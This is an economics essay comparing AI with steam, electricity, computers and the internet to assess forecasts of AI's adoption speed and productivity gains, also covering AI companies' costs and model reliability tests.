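In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained that a useful new technology can make productivity appear to fall before it rises, because official statistics miss much of the complementary investment the technology needs.

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who handle 100,000 claims a year. It assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning the claims process around AI, and the other 90 handle 90,000 claims. Measured output per employee falls by 10%. The ten have produced a better process, which is valuable, but the insurer does not sell it and statisticians do not count it as output.

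The next year all 100 employees return to claims and handle 115,000. Measured productivity rises 28%, to 15% above where it started. Part of that 15% is a return on the year spent redesigning the process, but statisticians never counted the new process as capital, so they treat the whole gain as an improvement in methods. Measured productivity was therefore too low while the insurer was building the process and too high once the process was in use. When many firms in an economy do this at once, the path of measured productivity is shaped like a J.

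American factories followed a similar pattern. By Devine's figures, output per unit of capital in manufacturing fell by 30% between 1899 and 1919, then rose by 52% over the next ten years. But it had also fallen by 30% between 1879 and 1899, when factories had few electric motors, so electrification cannot explain the whole decline.

The J-curve is hard to test while it is happening. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes, the absence of large economy-wide effects from AI fits both slow integration and the early part of a J-curve. It would also fit a technology that disappoints. If the insurer's redesign had failed, its productivity would have dipped in the same way and then only returned to its old level. David likewise warned that firms can spend heavily on "blind alleys". A forecaster who relies on the J-curve should therefore look for direct evidence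 of the hidden investment, such as staff hours spent on training and redesign, and give a date by which the upturn should appear.

### Many technologies in many countries

Three histories are a small sample. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

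Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and separated the adoption lag from intensity of use. They plotted how the use of each technology changed over time, measuring it by, for example, the number of telephone lines relative to national income. The curves for different countries have much the same shape. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means the country uses it less. Because the curves are steep soon after arrival and then flatten, the researchers could estimate an arrival date even where the records began later.

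The average adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, was 42 years. The 37 years that American factories took to go from 10% to 90% electric drive is not comparable, because it measures spread within a country. The 42-year figure is therefore the wrong one for forecasting how long AI will take to spread through the United States.

Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags had shrunk over two centuries, most of all in poor countries, but that differences in how intensively countries used technologies had grown. On average, countries outside the West used a technology about 47% as intensively as Western countries. In their model, differences in diffusion alone multiply the income gap between Western and other countries by 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, while the actual gap grew by a factor of 3.9. If AI follows this pattern, it could reach every country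 within a few years and still widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo estimated average lags of 51 years for the telephone, 49 for electricity, 14 for the personal computer, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. They also found that poorer countries were catching up in how intensively they used technologies invented after 1990.

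However, that group contains only three generations of mobile network, and the data measure how many people live within reach of a signal, not how many use it. The 2-year lag is therefore a poor precedent for AI adoption, and the apparent catching-up may only show that network operators built masts quickly.

Newer technologies do not always arrive faster. The average lag was 56 years for solar power and 37 years for electric cars. The researchers counted from the first silicon cell in 1954 and a General Motors prototype of 1973. Extending the overall trend is also risky. Fink and colleagues fitted separate trends for advanced and developing economies, and the two lines cross for technologies invented around 1980. Taken literally, they imply that developing economies should now adopt new inventions before advanced economies do.

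### When to start the clock

The measured lag between a technology's invention and its spread can depend heavily on which date is chosen for the invention, as it does for the electric car. AI has the same problem because it has several plausible starting dates.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compare electricity, computers, the internet and AI on a common timeline. They distinguish a technology's breakthrough, its first usable product and when it became a mass standard. For AI, the breakthrough is AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that showed the power of neural networks. The first usable product is GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in 2019, and the mass standard is ChatGPT, from late 2022.

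Esposito and Zhang measure adoption from the first usable product. By the second quarter of 2026, seven years after GPT-2, 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs. The internet reached a similar level, 42%, about six years after it opened to commerce in 1995. Computers took sixteen years from the first mass-market machines of 1977 to reach 46%. They conclude that AI has spread quickly at work, but not at an unprecedented speed.

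Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, calls the speed of AI adoption unprecedented and says AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. Two years is roughly the time since ChatGPT's release, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of starting date.

The next table repeats Esposito and Zhang's comparison from their other two dates. They give no breakthrough or mass standard date for the internet, so the table uses 1983, Fink and colleagues' invention date, for the breakthrough and keeps 1995 for the mass standard.

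| Clock starts at | AI, years to 45% | Computers, years to 46% | Internet, years to 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough (2012, 1971, 1983) | 13.5 | 22 | 18 |
| First usable product (2019, 1977, 1995) | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Mass standard (2022, 1981, 1995) | 3.5 | 12 | 6 |

AI spread faster than computers in every row: 1.6 times as fast counting from the breakthrough and 3.4 times as fast counting from the mass standard. It spread slightly more slowly than the internet counting from the first usable product, but clearly faster counting from the breakthrough or the mass standard.

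GPT-2 is a doubtful match for the computers of 1977. A shopkeeper could buy an Apple II and do the accounts on it, whereas GPT-2 was a research model that wrote unreliable text and that few people outside software could run. ChatGPT was the first language model that most office workers could use, so late 2022 is a better counterpart to 1977 and 1995. Counting from then, AI took 3.5 years to reach a level that took the internet 6 years and computers 16.

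ChatGPT's release is a landmark because so many people adopted it. Any technology seems to spread fast if measured from when it took off, and a forecaster can't know whether a new technology has taken off yet. The fairest rule is probably to measure each technology from when an ordinary worker could first buy or use a product that did the job, whether or not many did.

Electricity's starting date is debatable too. Esposito and Zhang start in 1896, when a transmission line began carrying power from Niagara Falls to Buffalo, and find that motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years later. If the count starts in 1883, with the first electrically driven factory machinery, reaching that share took 21 years.

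The starting date matters just as much for productivity. Crafts put the lag at about 80 years for steam, from Watt's patent to the start of the peak period, and about 40 for electricity, from the first commercial power stations. The published version of the steam paper (Crafts 2004) gives about a hundred years, which matches the end of the peak period. For computers, the lag was 25 years from the microprocessor of 1971 to the surge of the late 1990s. Extrapolating from 80, 40 and 25 would give 15 years or less for AI, but that prediction depends on the starting dates chosen.

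The downward trend disappears if each lag is measured from the arrival of a version good enough for wide use. High-pressure boilers became economic in textile mills in the early 1840s, less than ten years before steam's peak period began. Hydroelectric power from Niagara came 23 years before the factory surge of the 1920s, and the first mass-market computers came 19 years before the surge of the late 1990s. Both sets of starting dates are defensible, so the evidence that each general-purpose technology pays off faster than the last is very weak.

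### What a few rich countries cannot show

The steam estimates come from Britain, and the histories of factory electricity and computers come mostly from the United States. Both countries were leaders in the technology concerned, with skilled engineers, investors and large markets, and they made much of the equipment themselves. Their experience is weak evidence of how quickly AI will benefit a country that has few programmers and buys its AI from abroad.

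It is also hard to separate causes using a single country's history. American factories electrified just as wages jumped, so we can't tell from the national record what electrification would have done alone. David and Wright compare the United States with Britain and Japan partly for this reason. Even three countries are too few to estimate separate effects for electricity, wages, management and economic conditions.

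The larger datasets cover many poor countries but omit technologies that never spread widely. Fink and colleagues, following Comin and Mestieri, deliberately chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so their average lag suffers from survivorship bias. Within their sample, differences between technologies explain about 58% of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries explain about 28%. Knowing which earlier technology AI most resembles would therefore help a forecaster more than knowing which country the forecast is for, but that resemblance can't be determined from the dataset.

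Some people expect AI to speed up its own integration. The historical record includes no technology that could do this, so forecasters can't use past lags alone to estimate how much time to subtract for this effect.

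## Turning the historical record into numbers for AI

Forecasters have applied the historical record to AI in two main ways. Some assume AI will cause a productivity boom as large as a past one. Others assume only that AI will spread as fast as a past technology did, and take the gain per user from experiments with AI. A rival method uses no history, and its best-known result is about a tenth as large as their forecasts.

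### Copying a past boom

In *AI and Growth* (2024), the economists Aghion and Bunel compared growth in labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) before, during and after two earlier booms.

| Labour productivity growth, % a year | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8 (1899–1913) | 3.1 (1921–32) | 1.4 (1933–38) |
| Information technology, United States | 1.4 (1984–95) | 2.2 (1996–2007) | 1.0 (2008–17) |

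Growth rose by 1.3 percentage points a year in the electricity boom and by 0.8 in the computer boom. Aghion and Bunel assume that AI will do the same for a decade from 2024. An extra 0.8 points a year compounds to 1.008¹⁰, or about 8% more output per worker after ten years, and an extra 1.3 points compounds to about 14%. This would be a large change for the United States, where productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

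The forecast also needs a date for the boom. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity raised productivity about thirty years after its invention. Machine learning became prominent in the 1990s, so the same lag puts AI's boom in the 2020s. Counting from ChatGPT's release would move it to the early 2050s. The boost would be the same size, but it would all come after the decade they are forecasting.

Aghion and Bunel subtract one growth rate from another, which treats the technology as the cause of the whole acceleration. That is defensible for American computing, since growth accounting for the late 1990s also attributes the whole acceleration to information technology. Their figure of 1.3 for Europe in the 1920s is harder to defend. They leave out 1914–20 to avoid the effects of the First World War and reconstruction, but Europe was surely still recovering in 1921.

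The subtraction can also make a technology look too small. Oliner and Sichel estimate that information technology was already adding 0.87 points a year to American productivity growth in the early 1990s, and 1.79 points in 1996–2001. The acceleration is only the difference. AI is starting from almost nothing, so a forecaster who expects it to match computing's full contribution should add about 1.8 points rather than the difference. But this assumes that older technologies will keep contributing as much as they do now.

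After both booms, growth fell below its earlier rate. Aghion and Bunel likewise expect AI's boost to end once the whole economy has adopted it, unless AI also speeds up discovery of new ideas, an effect their figures exclude. Public budgets already depend on how long the gains last. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that the US Congressional Budget Office first added an AI productivity adjustment to its projections in February 2026. If the recent rise in productivity proves temporary, federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over ten years.

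### Copying only the speed

*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, an OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), uses history more sparingly. For each sector, it multiplies the gain on a task when a worker uses AI, the share of tasks that AI can speed up, and the share of firms that will use AI in their core business by 2034. Only the share of firms is based on earlier technologies.

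The assumed gain per task is 30%, the average of the three most precise experimental estimates. In finance, software and other knowledge-intensive services, AI can speed up 50% of tasks if it stays as capable as the language models of 2023, or 80% with additional software built on those models. In farming, mining and construction, the share is about 10% to 30%.

The adoption projections start from each country's current level and follow an S-shaped curve at one of three speeds. The slow curve is based on the spread of electricity, the medium one on computers and the internet, and the fast one on mobile phones. The projected share of American firms using AI in their core business in 2034 ranges from 30% on the slow curve to about 60% on the fast one.

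In a knowledge-intensive sector, for example, slow adoption and the AI of 2023 raise productivity by about 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.30, or 4.5%, over the decade. Fast adoption and more capable AI raise it by 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 14.4%, which is more than three times as much. Replacing the adoption speed of electricity with that of mobile phones doubles the gain. The rest of the increase comes from assuming more capable AI, an assumption that isn't based on the historical record.

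Filippucci and colleagues estimate that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to economy-wide labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. The estimates for Italy and Japan are lower partly because the five sectors most exposed to AI make up only about 15% of their economies, compared with about a quarter of the American economy. Firms in Italy and Japan also use less AI today, so their projected adoption starts from a lower level.

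*Miracle or Myth?*, an earlier OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, equivalent to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. The abstract of a later version, quoted in the Japanese blog post *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025), raises the range for total factor productivity to 0.3 to 0.9 points.

An adoption speed copied from an earlier technology can turn out to be wrong within a year or two. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) bases its adoption path on the commercial web and cloud computing. On that path, 40% to 50% of workers use AI by the end of its first decade, according to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a compilation of 14 forecasts. That share of American workers already used AI by mid-2026.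 The OECD's figures have not become outdated in this way, because they count only firms that use AI systematically in their core business, while many of the workers who use AI may only draft an occasional email with it.

### Multiplying tasks by savings

The economist Daron Acemoglu used no earlier technology. His paper, which first circulated in 2024, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. The theorem holds that when an activity becomes cheaper, the economy's total factor productivity rises by the saving multiplied by the activity's share of GDP. If haircuts are 1% of GDP and a new tool makes them 10% cheaper, the gain is 0.1%. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied this to AI as follows:

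1. Tasks that AI could speed up account for 19.9% of GDP.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks.
3. On these tasks AI saves 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year.

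Many comparisons quote 0.71%, the result in a draft from April 2024. Acemoglu thought even his main estimate might be too high, because the experiments behind the 27% used tasks that are easy to learn and have clear right answers. Allowing for harder tasks reduced the total to about 0.53%. His estimate has barely changed since then. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported it in June as roughly 0.55% over the next decade.

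Aghion and Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into the formula from Acemoglu's draft and got almost ten times his answer.

| Input | Acemoglu's draft | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could speed up, share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
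| Rise in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

The estimates differ because Aghion and Bunel are more optimistic about three inputs, and the effects of those inputs multiply. Their median estimate is 0.68 points a year, but other inputs they consider reasonable give anything from 0.07 to 1.24. The formula is therefore no more precise than the comparison with past booms, but critics can see which number to dispute.

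### Which inputs are out of date

The 23% is the most outdated of these figures. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, and measures how often such software was worth its cost at the time. Acemoglu's calculation holds that share fixed for ten years. Aghion and Bunel point out that, in the same study, the share rises to about 50% after ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, the rate at which computing prices had been falling, and to about 80% if costs halve every year.

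The 19.9% is also too low for a ten-year forecast. It reflects what the language models of 2023 could do, and developers have since released agents that carry out long tasks with little help. Actual use is already approaching 19.9%. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from The Anthropic Institute, estimates that workers were using Claude for significant parts of 14% of all work by late 2025. The paper calls this estimate conservative because it leaves out tasks with little use and gives half weight to tasks where the AI only assists.

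Acemoglu's 27% saving has held up better. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI raises output on a task by between 35% and 57%, depending on the scenario. At 35%, the same work takes 26% less time, which almost matches Acemoglu's figure. Estimates from conversations with Claude imply that people work about five times as fast with it, but these probably leave out much of the time people spend checking and correcting the results.

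Updating the inputs can change the estimate a great deal. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the same accounting framework as Acemoglu, with data from its Economic Index on how people use Claude, and estimated a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. But people bring Claude the tasks it does well, so usage records are open to the same objection that Acemoglu made to the experiments.

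The newest full calculation, a September 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues, provides inputs for a rough check on Acemoglu's forecast. They estimate that people use AI on about 10% of the occasions when it could help with that 14% of work, so AI is involved in 1.4% of all work. Multiplying 1.4% by the gain per task (0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms) and by labour's 60% share of income gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.25% to 0.4%. On these assumptions, AI had already delivered around half of Acemoglu's ten-year total by mid-2026, so his forecast is probably too low even if use grows no faster than it has so far.

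Acemoglu counters that the remaining work is harder to automate. He told Lichtenberg that large gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most mental work, and that current models do too many parts of real jobs badly. If he is right, the next 1.4% of work will take longer to automate than the first.

### Putting the results on one scale

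Some of these forecasts are for total factor productivity and others are for labour productivity. Labour productivity rises more because better methods make equipment more profitable, so firms buy more of it, which further raises output per worker. If capital eventually grows in line with output, labour productivity rises by the gain in total factor productivity divided by labour's share of income. With a share of two-thirds, this means multiplying the gain by 1.5, which *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024) describes as the standard conversion. The table uses this conversion where necessary.

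| Forecast | Points a year, as published | Measure | Labour productivity after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Total factor productivity | +1% |
| *Miracle or Myth?*, United States | 0.25–0.6 | Total factor productivity | +4% to 9% |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | 0.68 | Total factor productivity | +10% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, United States | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity | +4% to 14% |
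| Aghion and Bunel, from past booms | 0.8–1.3 | Labour productivity | +8% to 14% |

Aghion and Bunel's two methods agree better than their published figures suggest, since 0.68 points of total factor productivity equals about 1 point of labour productivity. Converting the figures only slightly narrows the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and the past booms, which imply 13 to 21 times his gain before conversion and 8 to 14 times after.

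Most of the remaining gap comes from what each method counts. Acemoglu counts the savings on tasks that people already do. Estimates based on past booms also include the effects of new products, reorganised firms, later inventions and anything else that raised growth in those years. Survivorship bias inflates these estimates further.

Factory electrification shows how both methods could be right. An economist applying Acemoglu's method to an American factory in the 1890s would have counted only the coal that group drive saved, worth less than 1% of costs. That forecast would have been accurate for the next ten years but far too low over thirty, because the large gains came only with unit drive. So the dispute is partly about whether firms will reorganise around AI before or after the mid-2030s. Aghion and Bunel's only evidence that it will be before is their thirty-year lag, and that evidence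 depends on counting the lag from the 1990s.

### The range of published forecasts

The 14 forecasts that Cunningham compiled range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. Seven are entirely below 1 point, and twelve are no higher than 2.8. The other two, at 18 and 30 points, come from models in which AI takes over most or all human work within about twenty years. The size of a forecast therefore depends mainly on whether the forecaster assumes AI will be able to do nearly everything people do.

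Averaging the list can mislead because it mixes figures for total factor productivity, labour productivity and GDP. The 18 and 30 are also total growth rates, so the extra growth in those models is a few points lower. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the model behind the 30, has said he does not expect US growth to average 30% a year over the next ten years.

The forecasts also draw on one another. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe, 0.2 points a year, takes all three of its main inputs from Acemoglu, and Penn Wharton uses his 23%. The Bank for International Settlements assumed a productivity gain of 1.5 points because Goldman Sachs and another group had published similar figures. Goldman Sachs had noted that its own 1.5 points was about the size of the boost that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. Several forecasts near 1.5 points are therefore much weaker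 evidence than they seem.

### Checking against past growth

Past growth rates can also test a forecast made by other means. Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios for the American economy, without assigning them probabilities. The scenarios differ in how much work AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps. The researchers use history mainly as a reason to assume less use in 2030 than the recent growth of chatbots might suggest, since earlier technologies spread slowly.

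| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Growth in total factor productivity, % a year | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

*What will our economic future look like?*, from Anthropic, compares its modest scenario to the internet, and describes its substantial scenario as bigger than the internet or the railroad and its extreme one as unprecedented. The modest scenario adds 0.4 percentage points of growth, a small gain for a technology that already reaches so many offices. Steam added about as much to British productivity growth at its peak, and information technology as a whole added more than four times as much in the late 1990s.

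The substantial scenario, with growth of 5.4%, is much more demanding. In the dot-com boom, the last comparable episode, American growth peaked at 4.7% in 1999. The economist Diane Coyle, writing for Cambridge's Bennett School in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), says that the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, taking it to around 5%. That point probably came from computers, software and communications together, but either way the substantial scenario adds 3.4 points, over three times as much.

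Coyle likens the extreme scenario to the growth that took China from poverty to high technology in a quarter of a century. That comparison may make the scenario seem more plausible than it is. Cunningham quotes a description of 12% as the peak growth rate of East Asian economies in the twentieth century, and those countries could copy methods that richer ones had already developed. The United States would have to exceed that rate using methods nobody has tried. However, the scenario's 15.4% growth is for a single year and need not last for decades as China's boom did.

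A forecast of unprecedented growth needs strong evidence, but the lack of precedent does not make such growth impossible. No earlier technology could do half of all office and professional work, which is roughly what AI does in the extreme scenario. The comparison with earlier technologies shows how much that forecast depends on AI being different. Whether AI is different enough to support the forecast depends largely on how far Korinek and colleagues have allowed for bottlenecks, the steps that AI does not speed up.

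Coyle also objects that almost all economists who build such models ask how much more AI would let people produce, while few ask what people would want the extra output for. In her view, growth comes from meeting human needs, and a problem stops driving growth once technology has solved it. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth, they had to work less than half a second. Everyone depends on electricity today, yet generating it makes up only about 2% of British GDP. She expects AI's share of the economy to similarly shrink as its output becomes cheap, and spending to move to things such as trusted relationships and handmade goods.

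Hulten's theorem supports part of this. Halving the cost of an activity that is 20% of GDP raises productivity by roughly 10%, but once the activity has shrunk to 2% of GDP, halving its cost again adds only about 1%. The scenarios already include this effect, because Korinek and colleagues assume that people spend a smaller share of their income on tasks that become cheaper.

The models help much less with Coyle's other point, because they do not predict which new goods and services people will want. That omission could make the forecasts too low as easily as too high. An estimate of what electricity would save on candles and lamp oil would have missed the refrigerators and washing machines that households with electric light went on to buy. Penn Wharton warns that its projection leaves out new products, and Acemoglu thinks AI would help workers most by letting them do things they could not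 do before. A forecaster who accepts Coyle's objection should therefore widen the range in both directions rather than simply cut the estimate.

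## Testing the comparison with software

AI reaches people in much the same way as software. A person opens a website or an app on a device they already own and starts using it within minutes. The company that runs the model can improve it for every customer overnight, without requiring them to install machinery or rewire a building. If ease of delivery determines how fast a technology spreads, AI should spread as fast as a successful app. It should also make money the way an app does, because a software company pays to write a program once and can then sell millions of copies at almost no further cost.

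Recent sales figures support the claim about distribution. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old. New models clearly reach paying customers quickly. That share overstates how readily existing customers switch, though, because much of the revenue is new. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, and new customers usually start with a recent model.

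### Personal computers, the internet and smartphones

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, from October 2025, treats AI as the fourth in a series of computing revolutions, each of which automated a more complex task and spread faster than the last.

| Technology | Task automated | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | Processing data | About 10% of the world's population by the mid-1990s |
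| Internet | Finding and sharing information | About 50% by 2018 |
| Smartphones | Personal communication and mobile data | Over 60% by 2020 |
| AI | Processing knowledge and making decisions | Hundreds of millions of users within one to two years |

The paper concludes that AI is the fastest-spreading technology in history, but the table's last row counts users, while the others give shares of the world's population. Of about 8 billion people, 400 million users is 5% and 800 million is 10%. Personal computers took nearly two decades to reach 10%, so AI has still spread much faster. But neither the table nor the popular chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users gives a reason to expect AI to reach 50%.

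The paper also mentions billions of people who use AI through search engines and office software, many of whom never chose it. When someone searches for a train time and gets an AI summary above the results, AI has been deployed to them, but this is much weaker evidence of adoption than buying a computer was in 1985.

Part of the acceleration occurred because each wave builds on the ones before it, as the paper points out. By the time ChatGPT appeared, most people in rich countries already had the devices and connections it needed. This is a good reason to expect people to start using AI quickly, but not to expect companies to reorganise quickly, because widespread smartphone ownership doesn't help an insurer redesign its claims department.

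The series may be more useful for forecasting who controls AI. In each earlier wave, many people used the technology but a few companies dominated its supply, such as Microsoft and Apple in personal computers and Google on the internet. Open-source projects limited their power. The paper predicts that AI will follow this pattern, and so far a few companies sell most of the leading models. Their positions look less secure than Microsoft's once did. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, although the two companies count sales through partners differently.

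### Cost

Each AI answer uses chips and electricity, so the supplier's costs rise with use. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion developing a product and charge customers $10 a year. One sells software and has no further costs. The other sells AI and spends $6 a year serving each customer. With 200 million customers in the first year, the software company makes a profit of $1 billion and the AI company loses $200 million. With 400 million, the software company makes $3 billion and the AI company makes $600 million.

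OpenAI's accounts look more like the second company's. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third. The adjusted operating loss, which usually leaves out items such as pay in shares, rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, so adjusted costs must have risen by about $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. The loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%, as a software company's would when sales grow, but OpenAI still spent more than two dollars for each dollar it took in.

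Anthropic is much closer to making a profit. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Excluding share-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations, the company made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19% a quarter earlier. A software company's margin normally widens when sales jump by 47%, but Anthropic's narrowed because it needed more computing capacity and had to pay high prices for it.

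Anthropic explains in its prospectus that it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing capacity rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Unlike a software company, which never runs out of copies to sell, an AI company can run out of chips and then has to pay more, charge more or turn customers away.

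To avoid this, Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) estimates that the company's annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. Its customers have made no matching commitment, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that they can leave whenever they like. Electricity companies had a similar problem when they built power stations before they knew how much power people would buy.

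These accounts don't show what it costs to answer one more question, because they combine that cost with research and the training of new models. Answering questions may be very profitable on its own. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, puts one of the company's margins at 85%. That figure must leave out large costs, since the adjusted margin on the whole business is 15%. Still, it suggests that chips and power don't necessarily rule out software-like margins. But if most revenue comes from models less than six months old, the company has to keep paying to train a new "first copy" to stay in business.

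Falling prices have the opposite effect. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts". Anthropic estimates that price reductions and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher, so customers paid roughly 3% less on average for the same usage.

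That is a modest fall for one quarter, but it probably understates how fast AI is getting cheaper, because a newer model can do more with the same amount of computing. In tests of easy questions described below, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used an average of 382 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to reason about each question. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, used 204 and was right more often. If a token costs about the same to produce on both models, the cost of reasoning about each question fell by almost half.

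Customers have responded to lower prices by using far more AI, so total spending has gone up. Much of that spending depends directly on how much they use. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charges for tokens and a smaller part from subscriptions. Unlike an office that has already bought a word processor, an office that pays for tokens spends more with each letter it writes, so it has a reason to ask whether another thousand letters are worth the money.

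A forecaster who relies on software will therefore overestimate how much AI companies earn on a given level of sales, and may overestimate how fast heavy use will spread while computing capacity is scarce. The comparison is much better for first use, because a firm can try AI for a few dollars, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors.

### Reliability

An ordinary program normally produces the same output when given the same input in the same circumstances. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

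In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google and Google DeepMind measured how often this happens. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked each of 18 models every question six times, then calculated the chance that a model would answer correctly on all 16 attempts at a family, four for each variant.

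The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter test they averaged 86%, and the best of them reached 92%.

If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

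These repeatable failures are like ordinary software bugs, since a company can find them by testing and send such cases to a person. Intermittent failures are harder to find. A task that fails one time in twenty will pass ten trial runs in a row 60% of the time, so a company could approve it and discover the problem later. Testing a similar task doesn't help much either, because when one of the twelve best models failed in a family of tasks, it usually failed on only one of the four variants.

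Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had got wrong, and they didn't let the models use tools such as a calculator or code. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of how reliable AI is in an ordinary office. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, so a firm that processes text has less to worry about than one that counts stock from photographs.

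People made mistakes too. Working without calculators or other aids, they correctly answered the original question in each family 90.8% of the time, even though the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of four people could solve. Each person answered a question only once, so we don't know how people would do over 16 attempts. A manager choosing between AI and a clerk should still compare AI's error rate with the clerk's actual error rate, not a spreadsheet's.

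Reliability is also improving quickly. On the 16-attempt test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74%. GPT-6 Astra scored 83% and GPT-6.2 Astra 92%.

Some of this reliability costs money every time someone uses the model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63% when set to reason briefly and 81% when set to reason at length. Longer reasoning raised the score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks. A firm can therefore pay for more computing to reduce mistakes in arithmetic, but for images it mostly has to wait for a better model, whereas a pocket calculator is reliable without either.

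A forecaster who relies on software's record is likely to expect AI to take over work where nobody looks at each result, such as reading meters from photographs, sooner than it will. The record is still a fair guide for work where a person sees every result and can easily discard a bad one, such as drafting emails.

### Function

Most software is a tool that a worker operates. A spreadsheet adds up a column, but an accountant decides which numbers go in it and what to do about the total. An AI agent told to prepare the accounts can find the invoices, fill in the spreadsheet and write to any supplier whose figures don't match.

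This matters most for forecasts of the size of AI's market. Suppose an insurer pays a claims handler $60,000 a year and spends $1,500 a year on the handler's software. A program that makes the handler 10% faster is worth about $6,000 a year. An agent that does 60% of the handler's work is worth about $36,000 a year, before the cost of running and supervising it. A forecast based on companies' current software spending would start from the $1,500 and would probably be far too low.

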